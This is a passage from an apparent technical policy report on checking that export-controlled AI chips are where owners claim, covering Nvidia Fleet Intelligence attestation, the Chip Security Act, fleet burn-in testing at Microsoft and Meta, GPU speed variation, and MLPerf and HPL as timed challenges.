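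Nvidia says the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as one very large training cluster. It did not say how many are Hopper chips without attestation. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not give a start date or explain how it would verify locations in an audit.

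The Tom's Hardware report describes a case where the requirement could help. US prosecutors accuse people associated with the server maker Super Micro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The alleged scheme used false paperwork and dummy server shells, while the real machines travelled on after inspections. A shell has no device key, so it could not produce a Blackwell GPU's daily attestation. Smugglers would have to extract the key or keep the real server connected and relay its answers. If the missing machines held Hopper chips, an ordinary computer could keep reporting plausible readings in their place.

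A server can also disappear from the system for innocent reasons. One command removes a server's credentials, and Nvidia recommends it for retiring a machine or fixing login problems. The inventory report records when the server left, so an auditor can ask why. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change that, so an audit scheme would need a fixed minimum retention period. It would probably also need a site visit for every unexplained departure.

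### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia's requirement anticipates a proposed law, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, the bill would require companies to add a location verification mechanism to export-controlled advanced chips within six months of enactment. Exporters would have to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with, and the Commerce and Defense Departments would study further security mechanisms.

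TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the bill's original wording, which calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. This leaves much for the Commerce Department to decide. Infobae, drawing on MIT Technology Review, lists site inspections, sworn company statements, and signals from the chip itself as possible ways to comply.

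The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the act needed to enter the final defence package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the negotiations. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland wrote that the act would oblige the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion. Fleet Intelligence might already meet that requirement.

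Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that paperwork has failed to stop smugglers and that the technology to do better exists. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, argued for the act by citing criminal charges over billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips and said that China's AI industry depends heavily on American technology. Cotton argued that better security would let the United States sell more chips abroad, and his bill also asks the Commerce Department for ways to make export controls more flexible.

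The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. A Reuters report in The Standard mentions compliance costs as another concern for Nvidia. Infobae reports that in October Nvidia described the known diversion as negligible beside the computing capacity China already has.

It has become harder to argue that tracking is unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor in the House, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but it has since made its tracking software compulsory for some customers. The objection that the technology is untested is still partly valid, because Nvidia has not explained how the location check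 works and outsiders cannot judge how well it resists cheating.

The bill also covers only a chip's location. It would not disable a diverted chip or flag a broken one in the right country. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online.

### Fleet Intelligence against the seven requirements

The table judges attestation and health readings separately, because they fail in different places.

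| Requirement | Attestation, Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Health readings, all generations |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | Yes, a nonce in the signed report | No |
| Answer cheap to check | Yes, signatures and hashes | Nothing independent to check against |
| Speed only the claimed model reaches | No speed test | Only what the host reports |
| Load on the whole chip | None | None beyond the customer's own jobs |
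| Answer tied to the device key | Yes | No |
| Healthy chips pass reliably | Probably, except during outages and firmware changes | Errors call for repair and say little about identity |
| Bearable cost | Yes | Yes |

Attestation does well on the items that need only cryptography but poorly on the third and fourth, which are meant to show that the key belongs to a complete accelerator. The health readings describe the parts that the signature leaves out. But they come from the host without a signature, so they help an honest operator and offer little protection against a dishonest one.

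The service's integrity check can return "Pending", "Unsupported" or "Unknown" as well as verified or unverified, which helps avoid false alarms because a network fault need not be mistaken for smuggling. An auditor would still have to decide how long a chip may remain "Unknown". A long limit lets a cheat block the check and blame the network, but with a short one, an outage at Nvidia could put thousands of honest customers in breach on the same day.

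Fleet Intelligence already has a program on every enrolled server, a way to deliver nonces and a daily schedule, which is much of what a timed workload would need. But to run one, the agent would have to interrupt customers' jobs, and Nvidia would have to give up its promise that the agent is read-only. Some customers accepted the software on that basis, and operators outside the United States may be especially reluctant to let an American company run programs on their GPUs for a US government audit.

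The regulator would also depend heavily on Nvidia, which sells the chips, runs the attestation service and signs the inventory. The inventory file contains the attestation results but not the GPU's signed evidence, so an auditor with only the file cannot repeat the check. Nvidia could fix this without new hardware by including the evidence and the nonce. The Bureau of Industry and Security could then verify the signatures itself and choose the nonces.

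## Burn-in and fleet validation at Microsoft and Meta

Nvidia's tracking service reads a GPU's counters, but operators also test their machines by running computations on them. They run burn-in tests on new and repaired servers and scan the fleet for chips that have begun to produce wrong results. These tests have produced a large record of how fast genuine accelerators run, which a verifier would need to set a fair time limit for a challenge.

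### From delivery to production

*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests a server goes through on its way into Meta's data centres. The chip's manufacturer runs automatic test patterns on every device and sorts the devices by performance. An integrator, which assembles servers into racks, tests the racks for a few days to a week. When the racks arrive, Meta connects them to its network and runs burn-in with test applications for a few hours to a couple of days.

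Accelerator clusters may need longer testing. The server vendor RDP publishes a schedule that starts with two to four hours of DCGM's level 3 tests and a short run of LINPACK, the supercomputing benchmark. All the machines then run LINPACK together near full power for one or two days. After that, they go through a day of network tests, two complete shutdowns and one or two days of real training, and the last 48 hours must pass without an error. The schedule takes five to seven days, though it is a vendor's recommendation and operators may do less. AWS's *GPU Stress Testing* combines DCGM with a separate program, GPU Burn, to check the power supply and whether all the GPUs perform alike. AMD asks buyers of its accelerators to test compute, memory, data transfer and power on one server before testing the others and the network. Yeruva (2026) explains in *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap*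 that such care is needed because a single weak link in one server can slow an entire training job.

Burn-in misses most faults. In an example from *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), a few days of testing before deployment found 12 percent of the defective machines, and tests in service found another 29 percent.

Operators therefore repeat the tests. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs the same benchmarks on every server in a cluster when the server enters service, then weekly or after maintenance. The test program stays the same, so a different result must come from the hardware or from the software around it, such as a driver or firmware update. The tool stores each result with the machine, the time and the software versions. An operator can compare a GPU with its neighbours and with its own speed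 when it was new, so routine testing already produces a performance baseline for each chip.

### SuperBench

Microsoft faced a harder version of this problem in Azure, where customers rent the machines and complain when a job slows down. In its A100 clusters, 38 percent of incidents took more than a day to resolve. In *SuperBench*, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) partly blame spare hardware. When a row of an A100's HBM goes bad, for example, the GPU switches to a spare row invisibly to the software. Customers' workloads ran more slowly on 5.6 percent of servers that had replaced rows after one to ten memory errors, and on 83 percent of those with more than ten errors.

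Microsoft's SuperBench is a set of 24 benchmarks that produce 2,441 measurements on each server. Some test one component or operation at a time, such as matrix multiplication, memory copies, the links between GPUs, disks or the network card. Others briefly train well-known models, including BERT and GPT-2. One test multiplies matrices while the GPUs exchange data, because Microsoft had found A100 servers that passed separate compute and communication tests but slowed down when they did both at once. A challenge workload that tested the parts of a chip one at a time would miss the same fault.

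Microsoft had no list of bad servers from which to derive a pass mark, and a chip's specifications do not predict its speed on a real workload. Xiong and colleagues calculate the mark from the fleet's own results. For two sets of measurements, let *F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*) be the share of each set at or below the speed *x*. The distance between them is

*d* = ∫ |*F*₁ − *F*₂| / max(*F*₁, *F*₂) d*x*,

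scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and their similarity is 1 − *d*. The software picks the server whose results are most similar to everyone else's as the reference. It sets aside every server with a similarity of 0.95 or less, picks a new reference from the rest, and repeats until all the remaining servers are above 0.95. From then on, a server fails if it falls short of the reference by this measure on the slow side. A faster server always passes. For a test that returns one number, with speeds scaled so that the faster is 1, the distance is the relative gap, so a server fails if it is at least 5 percent slow.

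Running all 24 benchmarks before every job would take too long, so a second program decides when to test and what to run. It considers testing a server when the server joins the cluster, is about to start a customer's job, or has had an incident, and it also checks high-risk servers regularly. A statistical model trained on four months of incidents estimates each server's chance of an incident from its running time and history. The average time to the next incident fell from 719 hours after a server's first incident to 152 hours after its twentieth.

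Suppose a job needs 100 servers and each has a 0.5 percent chance of an incident while it runs. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 percent. If the operator will accept 10 percent, the program adds benchmarks one at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most risk per minute of testing. It assumes that benchmarks that found a share *C* of past defects will reduce the risk *p* to *p*(1 − *C*), so here it would stop once the chosen tests had covered about 75 percent of past defects. If the risk were below 10 percent at the start, it would skip testing.

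Xiong and colleagues report that SuperBench rejected 10.4 percent of the servers in a 90-day build-out of more than 24,000 A100s. The network-card test flagged 6 percent, copies between main memory and the GPU flagged 2 percent, and matrix multiplication flagged only 0.23 percent. A challenge consisting only of matrix multiplication would therefore have passed about 98 percent of the servers that Microsoft judged defective. Many of those faults lay outside the GPU, so they would not matter to a verifier who only wants to identify the chip, but they would matter to one who wants to know how much training capacity an owner has. The full suite would be a poor test of identity, because it rejected about one in ten of these servers even though all of them were genuine and new.

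SuperBench's best-known result, a 22.6-fold increase in the time between incidents, comes from a 30-day simulation. Each server had an incident every 11.6 hours on average without testing, and every 262 hours with the tests SuperBench selected. Those tests took 8 hours per server, compared with 100 hours for running the full set at every job and incident. The simulation assumed that the full set would catch every fault, and that a bad server could be swapped for a good one in an hour with SuperBench but would take a day and a half to repair without it. Both assumptions favour testing, so the real gain is probably smaller.

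### Meta's scans for wrong answers

SuperBench mostly looks for slow machines, whereas Meta's scans look for silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Dixit and colleagues describe a case in which a processor calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of about 156, and rows went missing from a database. They estimate that about one device in a thousand has such a defect. Older studies of errors caused by cosmic rays assumed one fault per million devices.

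These defects are hard to find because they depend on the numbers involved. A faulty processor might multiply 3 by 5 correctly but get 3 times 4 wrong. Voltage, temperature and age also matter. Dixit and colleagues ran the same computation on one device every day, and it began to fail after six months, so a chip that passed burn-in can still go wrong later.

In AI training, a wrong number spreads quickly because the accelerators exchange results at every step. Meta (2025) describes two common outcomes. The error may produce an invalid value that spreads until the whole cluster halts, or a plausible but wrong value, after which the model stops improving for no visible reason. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), this kind of error disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models every one to two weeks, and Meta reported six incidents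 in a 54-day run.

Meta uses two main scanning tools, Fleetscanner and Ripple. Fleetscanner tests machines that are out of production. Because moving work off a server takes time, it runs when Meta has already emptied the machine for another reason, such as a firmware upgrade, a new operating system or a repair. It runs known inputs and compares the answers with stored correct ones. Ripple runs much shorter tests beside live work. Meta first measured how much these tests slowed each type of application, then adjusted their intensity to keep the effect small.

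| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| When it tests | During maintenance | Beside live work |
| Average test, from Meta's totals | About a minute | About 40 milliseconds |
| Share of detected defects it finds | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only this tool finds | 23% | 7% |
| Time to reach its coverage | 5 to 6 months | 15 days for the 70% that both tools find |

The defects that only Ripple finds appear when a processor switches rapidly between tests and ordinary work, which a long uninterrupted test does not reproduce. The figures cover a large subset of defects from one family of CPU faults, and Dixit and colleagues note that the split varies with the type of defect. GPUs may behave quite differently. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) described error patterns in data-centre GPUs as underexplored, and studied them by simulating faults in one GPU's logic gates for three million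 simulator-hours.

Meta has since sped up both scans and uses them on its AI hardware as well. By 2025 Fleetscanner covered the fleet every 45 to 60 days and Ripple did so within days. A third tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for suspicious patterns in application crashes instead of running tests. Meta says Hardware Sentinel outperforms the testing-based methods by 41 percent, but gives no separate figures for accelerators. Fleetscanner has also found hundreds of unusually slow machines, and Meta now treats such slowness as a distinct type of fault.

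Silent data corruption would complicate a challenge workload because a genuine chip could return a wrong answer. At Meta's rate, about 100 chips in a cluster of 100,000 would have a defect that causes it. A retry with new numbers might succeed, but a large matrix multiplication involves trillions of pairs of numbers and could trigger the defect every time. If the prover returns only a hash, one wrong entry would make the hash wrong. If the prover returns the full matrix, the verifier could recompute a sample of entries to distinguish a defective chip, which would get nearly all of them right, from a decoy that had skipped the work.

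### How much healthy GPUs differ in speed

Two GPUs of the same model rarely run at the same speed. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani et al., 2022) measured more than 90 percent of the GPUs in several American research clusters, including Summit, then the world's second-fastest supercomputer. Each GPU multiplied the same two large matrices 100 times. Within a cluster, the time typically varied by 7 to 9 percent of the median, excluding outliers. The slowest outlier took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU.

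Manufacturing differences and power limits explain most of the variation. Some chips need more power than others to run at a given clock speed, and a GPU lowers its clock when it reaches its power limit. Sinha and colleagues compared two V100s, an older Nvidia model, at the same temperature and the same 300-watt limit. One settled at 1,327 MHz and the other at 1,440 MHz, and their run times differed by 8 percent. Water cooling narrowed the range of temperatures but not the range of speeds. On a small cluster where the researchers could change the power limit, halving it to 150 watts doubled the variation from 9 to 18 percent.

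Performance varied by only about 1 percent on work that depends mainly on memory, because that work draws less power and the chips could stay at their top clock speed. It varied by 22 percent in training an image-recognition model across four GPUs, where the slowest GPU holds back the others.

Newer chips show the same pattern. In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 of Meta's GPUs, from the V100 to the H200. The times varied by 1.6 to 14 percent, depending on the hardware and the site. Ujeniya and colleagues found differences of up to 5 percent between identical parts in their clusters in Erlangen. The range was widest among Meta's H100s. Golden and colleagues measured 286,212 of them under full load and found average clock speeds from about 945 to 1,980 MHz.

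### Where to put the time limit

Suppose a verifier sends every chip the same matrix multiplication and the median chip takes 2.5 seconds, roughly the time on Summit. Assume also that the times are normally distributed and vary by 8 percent, the typical variation Sinha and colleagues report. The range they report would then cover 99.3 percent of chips, so the standard deviation would be about 1.5 percent. The table shows how different limits would affect 100,000 genuine GPUs.

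| Time limit | Margin over the median | Genuine chips that fail | Slowest device that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 s | 2% | about 8,900 | 98% of median speed |
| 2.60 s | 4% | about 350 | 96% |
| 2.65 s | 6% | about 3 | 94% |
| 3.75 s | 50% | almost none | 67% |

A 6 percent margin would fail more genuine chips than a normal distribution predicts, because real fleets have far more slow ones. To pass even the slowest outliers in the study, a verifier would need a 50 percent margin, which would admit any device with at least two thirds of the median speed.

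The time limit is harder to set for Meta's H100s. On the V100 clusters, matrix multiplication time had a nearly perfect negative correlation with clock speed. If the same holds for the H100, the slowest of Meta's chips takes about 2.1 times as long as the fastest. The server-module version of the H100 has a single-precision peak of about 67 TFLOPS at 1,980 MHz and about 32 at 945 MHz. A limit loose enough to pass all of Meta's chips would still exclude a single A100, which peaks at 19.5 TFLOPS, but two A100s sharing the work could meet it. If the verifier allowed only 4 percent more than the fastest H100's time, a cheat would need four A100s, but many genuine H100s would fail.

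Repeating the test does not solve this. Retries help with random delays, but Sinha and colleagues found that the slow GPUs were slow every time and tended to do badly on different workloads too, so an honest owner of a slow chip would keep failing.

A memory-heavy task might allow a tighter limit, since healthy chips differ little on it. A verifier could also set a separate limit for each chip based on its own baseline. Repeated runs on a single GPU typically varied by 0.12 percent on Summit and 0.44 percent on another V100 cluster. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) concludes that operators need to profile each GPU only once, because its relative speed stays the same over time.

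Other measurements are less encouraging. Sinha and colleagues found that a single AMD GPU typically varied by 6 percent, and Golden and colleagues found variation of 1 to 6.5 percent when they ran the same task 1,000 times on one Nvidia GPU. In their tests, heat accounted for 76 percent of the changes in clock speed, so moving a server to a warmer rack could push a chip past its limit, as could a lower power cap, which some owners set to save electricity. A limit set for each chip would probably need a margin of 7 to 10 percent and fixed power settings. That is still much tighter than a single limit for Meta's whole H100 fleet.

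Individual limits also depend on an honest baseline measurement. An owner could slow the chip down on the day of the measurement and later substitute a weaker device that meets the easy limit. Slowing a chip takes only administrator access, which Golden and colleagues used to hold a set of GPUs at 1,200 MHz for an experiment. A baseline is therefore much more trustworthy if the manufacturer records it before sale or an inspector watches the measurement. The verifier could also refuse to register any chip whose baseline is implausibly slow for its model.

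### Fleet validation against the seven requirements

Operators' tests are closer to a challenge workload than DCGM's default tests are. Operators already have a reason to vary the inputs, because a chip can fail on one pair of numbers and pass on another, and Meta recommends frequent tests on random values. SuperBench also generates random inputs, but it does so on the operator's own machines, as DCGM's memtest does.

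Fleetscanner can check answers with little compute because the correct ones are already on file, but stored answers require inputs chosen in advance. Meta also describes a method for live training that repeats random steps on a separate group of machines and stops if the results differ. This works with fresh inputs but requires doing those steps twice. SuperBench's benchmarks measure speed, so a verifier using them would also have to check the result.

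SuperBench is best at loading the whole machine, since its tests cover compute, memory, links and network, and some run together. It is poor at telling one accelerator model from another. It sets its pass threshold from the fleet under test, which was also the weakness of DCGM's old training mode, so a verifier would need reference results from machines that someone else had confirmed as genuine.

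None of these tools ties its results to the device key, because Microsoft and Meta already know which machine is which. An outside verifier would need the GPU to sign each baseline, or someone other than the owner to record it.

How serious a false alarm is depends on what the test is for. Sending a healthy server for repair wastes some time, but SuperBench's operators can replace the server from a pool of spares. Wrongly accusing a server's owner of smuggling is more serious, so a regulator would need a wider margin than Microsoft's 5 percent and a second check, such as a test under controlled cooling or an inspection, before drawing conclusions.

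Fleet validation is most useful as a guide to how much machine time testing takes. In simulation, SuperBench tested each server for 8 hours in 30 days, or about 1.1 percent of the time. Ripple uses about 100 million seconds a month across a fleet of millions of machines, less than two minutes per machine. It can use so little because it checks only whether answers are correct. A timed challenge needs the chip to itself, since other work would slow it down unpredictably, so Fleetscanner's approach of waiting for maintenance suits it better. But if a chip answers a challenge only every 45 to 60 days, its owner has more than six weeks to ship it abroad before anyone notices it is missing, and he knows when the next test is due because he schedules the maintenance.

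## MLPerf and LINPACK as tests of a whole cluster

Microsoft and Meta run most of their tests on one server at a time, but a regulator who wants to know how large a model an owner could train needs to measure thousands of accelerators working together. Two public benchmarks do this directly. MLPerf times systems on real AI work, and High-Performance LINPACK (HPL), the test behind the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, times them on one very large set of linear equations. Both have run on more than 10,000 accelerators at once, and the published results give a verifier a rough idea of how fast a genuine cluster should be.

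### What MLPerf measures

MLCommons' MLPerf training benchmark measures how fast a system can train a model to a target quality (*Benchmark Suite Results*). All participants train the same reference model on the same data. Without a target, a system could score well by processing data quickly while training the model badly, for example by rounding its numbers too coarsely.

MLCommons published the current round, version 6.1, on 16 November 2026. Nvidia (2026) lists the round's seven workloads, and the table gives one run for each. The times come from Google, the cloud provider CoreWeave, Nvidia's account of the previous round in June, and the article *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. GB200 and GB300 are Nvidia systems with Blackwell GPUs, Rubin is the generation after Blackwell, and Ironwood is Google's accelerator.

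| Workload | Task | Example of a run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Train a large language model | 10,240 GB300s, 1.38 minutes |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Improve a language model's coding by reinforcement learning | 640 Ironwoods, 18.02 minutes |
| gpt-oss 20B | Train a small language model | 72 GB200s, 17.18 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Train a small language model | 72 Rubins, 7.16 minutes |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Adapt an existing language model | 512 GB300s, 0.4 minutes (June) |
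| FLUX.1 | Train an image generator | 512 GB300s, 17.1 minutes (June) |
| DLRMv4 | Train a recommendation system | 128 Rubins, 1.4 times as fast as 128 GB300s |

The benchmarks cover only a short stretch of training, which is why a run with a 671-billion-parameter model can finish in 83 seconds. MLCommons (2026) calls the stretch used for gpt-oss 20B a "representative sliver". The short run keeps the test affordable, which a verifier would also want.

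MLPerf's workloads change often. Two of the seven in June had been removed by November, and of the nine in version 4.0, from 2024, only Llama 2 70B LoRA remains. A verifier would have to either keep running an old workload after everyone else had stopped tuning for it or set new time limits every few months.

MLPerf Inference measures how quickly a system answers requests with a trained model. A standard program called LoadGen sends the requests in one of four patterns, described in MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*. In the single-stream pattern, LoadGen waits for each answer before sending the next request, and the score is the time within which 90 percent of requests are answered. In the offline pattern, it sends all the requests together, and the score is the number of answers per second. The September 2026 round included a recommendation model, several large language models and a text-to-video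 model, according to AMD (2026). Separate servers can answer separate requests, so a large system's inference score is weak evidence that its servers are connected to each other.

### What a training time says about the cluster

DeepSeek-V3 is the best workload for judging a large cluster, because several companies ran it on clusters of different sizes in the same round. The last column of the table is the number of accelerators multiplied by the time.

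| Accelerator | Number | Minutes | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 256 | 31.96 | 136 |
| GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 137 |
| GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 236 |
| Ironwood | 2,048 | 5.03 | 172 |
| Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 232 |
| Rubin | 256 | 17.65 | 75 |
| Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 71 |

An eight-minute run could come from 1,024 GB300s or about half as many Rubins. The verifier learns the total computing power that took part but needs other evidence to work out the number of chips.

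The time also becomes less sensitive to missing GPUs as the cluster grows. Ten times as many GB300s cut it by a factor of only 5.8, because the GPUs spend more of a short run waiting for one another. If the trend between those two sizes is smooth, an owner missing a tenth of his 10,240 GPUs would finish about 8 percent, or seven seconds, later. A larger or longer workload would make the missing GPUs easier to detect but would use more GPU time.

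Software improvements can hide a much bigger shortfall. Nvidia raised the speed of its GB300s on DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOPS per GPU in three months without changing the hardware. An owner with the newer software could match the earlier time with 21 percent fewer GPUs. If the verifier tightened the limit for the best software, honest owners with older software would fail.

Two operators of the same chips can get different times in the same MLPerf round. Nvidia reports that its Rubin system kept more than 97 percent of its efficiency when it grew from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, which implies a time of about 16 minutes for 256 GPUs. CoreWeave, one of the more expert operators, took 17.65 minutes with 256 GPUs, up to a tenth longer. MLPerf results come from teams that tune for weeks, so they are closer to an upper limit on the performance of ordinary clusters than to an average.

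### Rules, divisions and peer review

MLPerf has two main divisions. In the closed division, according to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), submitters must use a mathematically identical model and the same starting procedure, training schedule and data processing. In the open division, they may change the model and the training method. A verifier would need the closed division, since a prover in the open one could pick a model that suits a cheaper chip.

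Even the closed division lets submitters choose how precisely they store numbers. MLCommons reports that submitters in June used several recipes for 4-bit arithmetic, all of which had to reach the same accuracy. Two honest clusters will therefore produce different trained models, so a verifier cannot check the result by comparing hashes.

MLPerf's training and inference rules both forbid a system from detecting that it is running the benchmark and behaving differently. The inference rules also forbid storing answers for reuse or building information about the test inputs into the software. No program could enforce all of these rules, because a legitimate optimisation for one type of model can look much like special treatment of the reference model. MLPerf therefore relies on competitors to read each other's code.

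MLPerf's submission rules require each company to upload its source code, its logs and a description of the machine, and to review at least one other submission. A reviewer who finds a problem files an objection citing the lines at fault and the rule they break. A committee with one vote per submitting company settles disputes, and members may vote on their own cases because their competitors are also on the committee. The committee can let a problem stand for one round if it changes performance by less than 2 percent. Results are published 26 days after submission, and any MLCommons member may still object afterwards. A published result counts as non-compliant if correcting it would lower its performance by more than 5 percent.

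MLPerf's peer review works because competitors such as AMD and Nvidia have an incentive to look for tricks in each other's code. No competitor reviews the code run on a cluster under inspection. An inspector could review it instead, but would have to do so at every test, and many operators would be reluctant to show their code.

Training benchmarks require several runs because models start from random numbers and some runs reach the target sooner by luck. Dell Technologies describes the version 3.0 rules, which required from 3 runs for a large language model to 40 for a medical imaging model. A checking program also compared each submission's learning speed with the reference's, since unusually fast learning suggests that someone has changed the task. A verifier who allowed only one run would have to widen the time limit to cover bad luck.

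### The compliance tests for inference

LoadGen uses random seeds to decide which inputs to send, in what order and when. Under MLPerf's 2024 rules, the working group chair released the seeds on the Friday before the submission deadline, so submitters knew the exact test sequence a week in advance. MLPerf added compliance tests that change one part of the benchmark and check whether the result changes suspiciously.

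TEST01 is meant to catch systems that do real work only when their answers are checked. LoadGen normally discards the answers during a speed run and judges accuracy in a separate run, so a system could return rubbish quickly in the first and correct answers in the second. In TEST01, LoadGen keeps a random sample of answers from a speed run, and a script compares them with the system's answers to the same inputs in the accuracy run. Rounding can cause differences without any cheating, so if the answers do not match, the script compares the accuracy of the two sets instead.

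TEST04 checks for cached results by having LoadGen send the same input repeatedly instead of the usual variety. A system that does the full computation every time runs at about its normal speed, while one that looks up stored answers runs much faster. The system fails if it beats its submitted score by more than a set margin, around 10 percent. MLPerf requires the test for only a few models, probably because repeating one input is a fair comparison only when all inputs take similar amounts of computation.

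TEST05 checks whether a system was tuned to LoadGen's known seeds. It replaces the seeds with other values, which changes the order and timing of the inputs, and compares the speed with the submitted score. A system tuned to the official sequence would slow down by more than the allowed margin. In 2024 MLPerf required TEST05 for six of the nine models on its list. A later list, in MLPerf's guide to the compliance tests, omits TEST05.

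The large language models on the later list have their own test, TEST06. It checks that the first token a system reports matches the first token of its final answer, that the answer stops at the end-of-sequence marker, and that the reported length is correct. Otherwise a system could claim credit for text it never generated.

None of these tests would stop a determined cheat, and MLPerf did not design them to. The submitter runs them on their own machine by copying audit.config into the folder where the benchmark starts, and LoadGen reads the changed settings from that file. A program that cheats can look for the same file and stop cheating when it is there. The replacement seeds also came in the file, so the submitter had them in advance. The guide describes the aim as "a basic level of compliance" and leaves further checking to outside audits.

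A verifier could improve on this by sending the seed at the start of the run and not announcing which run was the test. But the inputs would still come from a fixed public collection, which the seed only shuffles, so a prover could compute the answers to the whole collection once and store them. An inference challenge would therefore need newly written inputs as well as a new order.

### The arithmetic of HPL

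HPL solves *Ax* = *b* for the vector *x*, where *A* is an *n* × *n* matrix of random numbers. It removes one unknown at a time by subtracting multiples of one row from the rows below it. When *m* rows remain, a step changes about *m*² numbers, with one multiplication and one subtraction for each, so it takes about 2*m*² operations. Adding these up from *m* = *n* down to 1 gives about (2/3)*n*³ operations. Finding *x* from the reduced equations takes only about 2*n*² more.

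To check the answer, the verifier multiplies *A* by *x* and compares the result with *b*, which takes about 2*n*² operations. The two sides never match exactly because computers round, so HPL calculates a scaled error:

‖*Ax* − *b*‖ / (*ε* (‖*A*‖ ‖*x*‖ + ‖*b*‖) *n*).

Here ‖·‖ is a measure of size and *ε* is the rounding error of 64-bit numbers, about 10⁻¹⁶. The answer passes if the scaled error is below 16.

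For *n* = 250,000, the matrix fills 500 gigabytes at eight bytes per number, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of GPU memory in a server with eight H100s. Solving the system takes about 1.04 × 10¹⁶ operations, and checking the solution takes 1.25 × 10¹¹, about 83,000 times fewer. Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer, with 14,400 H100s, sustained 561 petaflops on HPL, or about 39 TFLOPS per GPU. Eight GPUs at that rate would need 33 seconds. The prover sends back only the solution *x*, which is two megabytes, whereas for a random check of a matrix product it must send the whole product.

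The verifier also needs *A*, but can generate it from a seed one row at a time and discard each row after use. This requires 62.5 billion random numbers, which one processor core can produce in about a minute at a billion numbers per second. For 10,000 H100s that each fill 64 gigabytes, *n* would be about 8.9 million and the run would take about 20 minutes. A single 64-core server could check the answer in about the same time, so verifying HPL takes little compute even at the scale of the largest clusters.

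### Making HPL fresh

The standard HPL program produces its matrix from a known generator with a seed fixed in the source code. The matrix for a given *n* is therefore the same on every machine, and a laptop with the answer to the example above stored in a two-megabyte file could return it instantly.

The verifier can prevent reuse of earlier work by supplying a seed that changes *A* itself. If only *b* were new, a prover who had saved the reduced form of the old matrix could find the new *x* in about 2*n*² operations, no more than the check requires.

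Jack Dongarra and Julien Langou showed in 2008 that HPL's matrix generator at the time produced identical columns at certain values of *n*. HPL's developers later replaced it with one that repeats far less often. The defect was minor for ranking supercomputers, but a verifier should assume that a cheat will look for any pattern that reduces the work. The verifier should therefore use a cryptographic generator.

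### Double precision and its shortcuts

HPL uses double precision because scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, but chip designers have begun to devote more of the chip to the lower precisions that AI uses. The server version of the H100 has about 34 TFLOPS of ordinary double-precision speed, and its tensor cores raise that to about 67 for matrix multiplication. The GB300, which set the fastest DeepSeek-V3 time in the current MLPerf round, has about 1.4 TFLOPS. Eight GB300s would need more than 15 minutes for the example that eight H100s finish in half a minute. A verifier who used HPL on a GB300 cluster would be measuring one of the least important parts of the chip, and one older H100 could stand in for more than twenty GB300s.

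A cheat could also reduce the matrix in 32-bit instead of 64-bit arithmetic, which is much faster on these chips, and then correct the rough answer in a few rounds. Each round computes the remaining error in 64-bit arithmetic and solves for a correction, which takes only about *n*² operations. The final *x* can be as accurate as one from a full 64-bit run. The TOP500 rules prohibit this method, along with fast multiplication algorithms that need fewer than the standard number of operations, but the scaled error cannot be used to detect either. A time limit based on ordinary HPL runs would be too loose for any chip that is much faster in 32 bits than in 64.

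The verifier could permit the shortcut and base the limit on the fastest mixed-precision method. The test would then load circuits closer to those that AI uses. The HPL-MxP benchmark already ranks supercomputers this way. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, scores more than eight times as high on it as on HPL.

HPL-MxP avoids rounding problems by using a matrix whose diagonal entries are far larger than the rest. With such a matrix, a prover can skip the factorization, which takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, and instead guess an answer and improve it with a few multiplications by *A*. HPL-MxP's rules require the full method, but a remote verifier receives only the solution *x*. A verifier would therefore have to use the random matrix of ordinary HPL, which resists this shortcut. But when a random matrix is large, 16-bit arithmetic is usually too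 coarse for the method's later corrections to work. In practice the challenge would measure the speed of 32-bit arithmetic, which is still not the kind AI chips do most.

### MLPerf and HPL against the seven requirements

| Requirement | MLPerf | HPL |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | No, public data and models | Only if the verifier chooses the seed |
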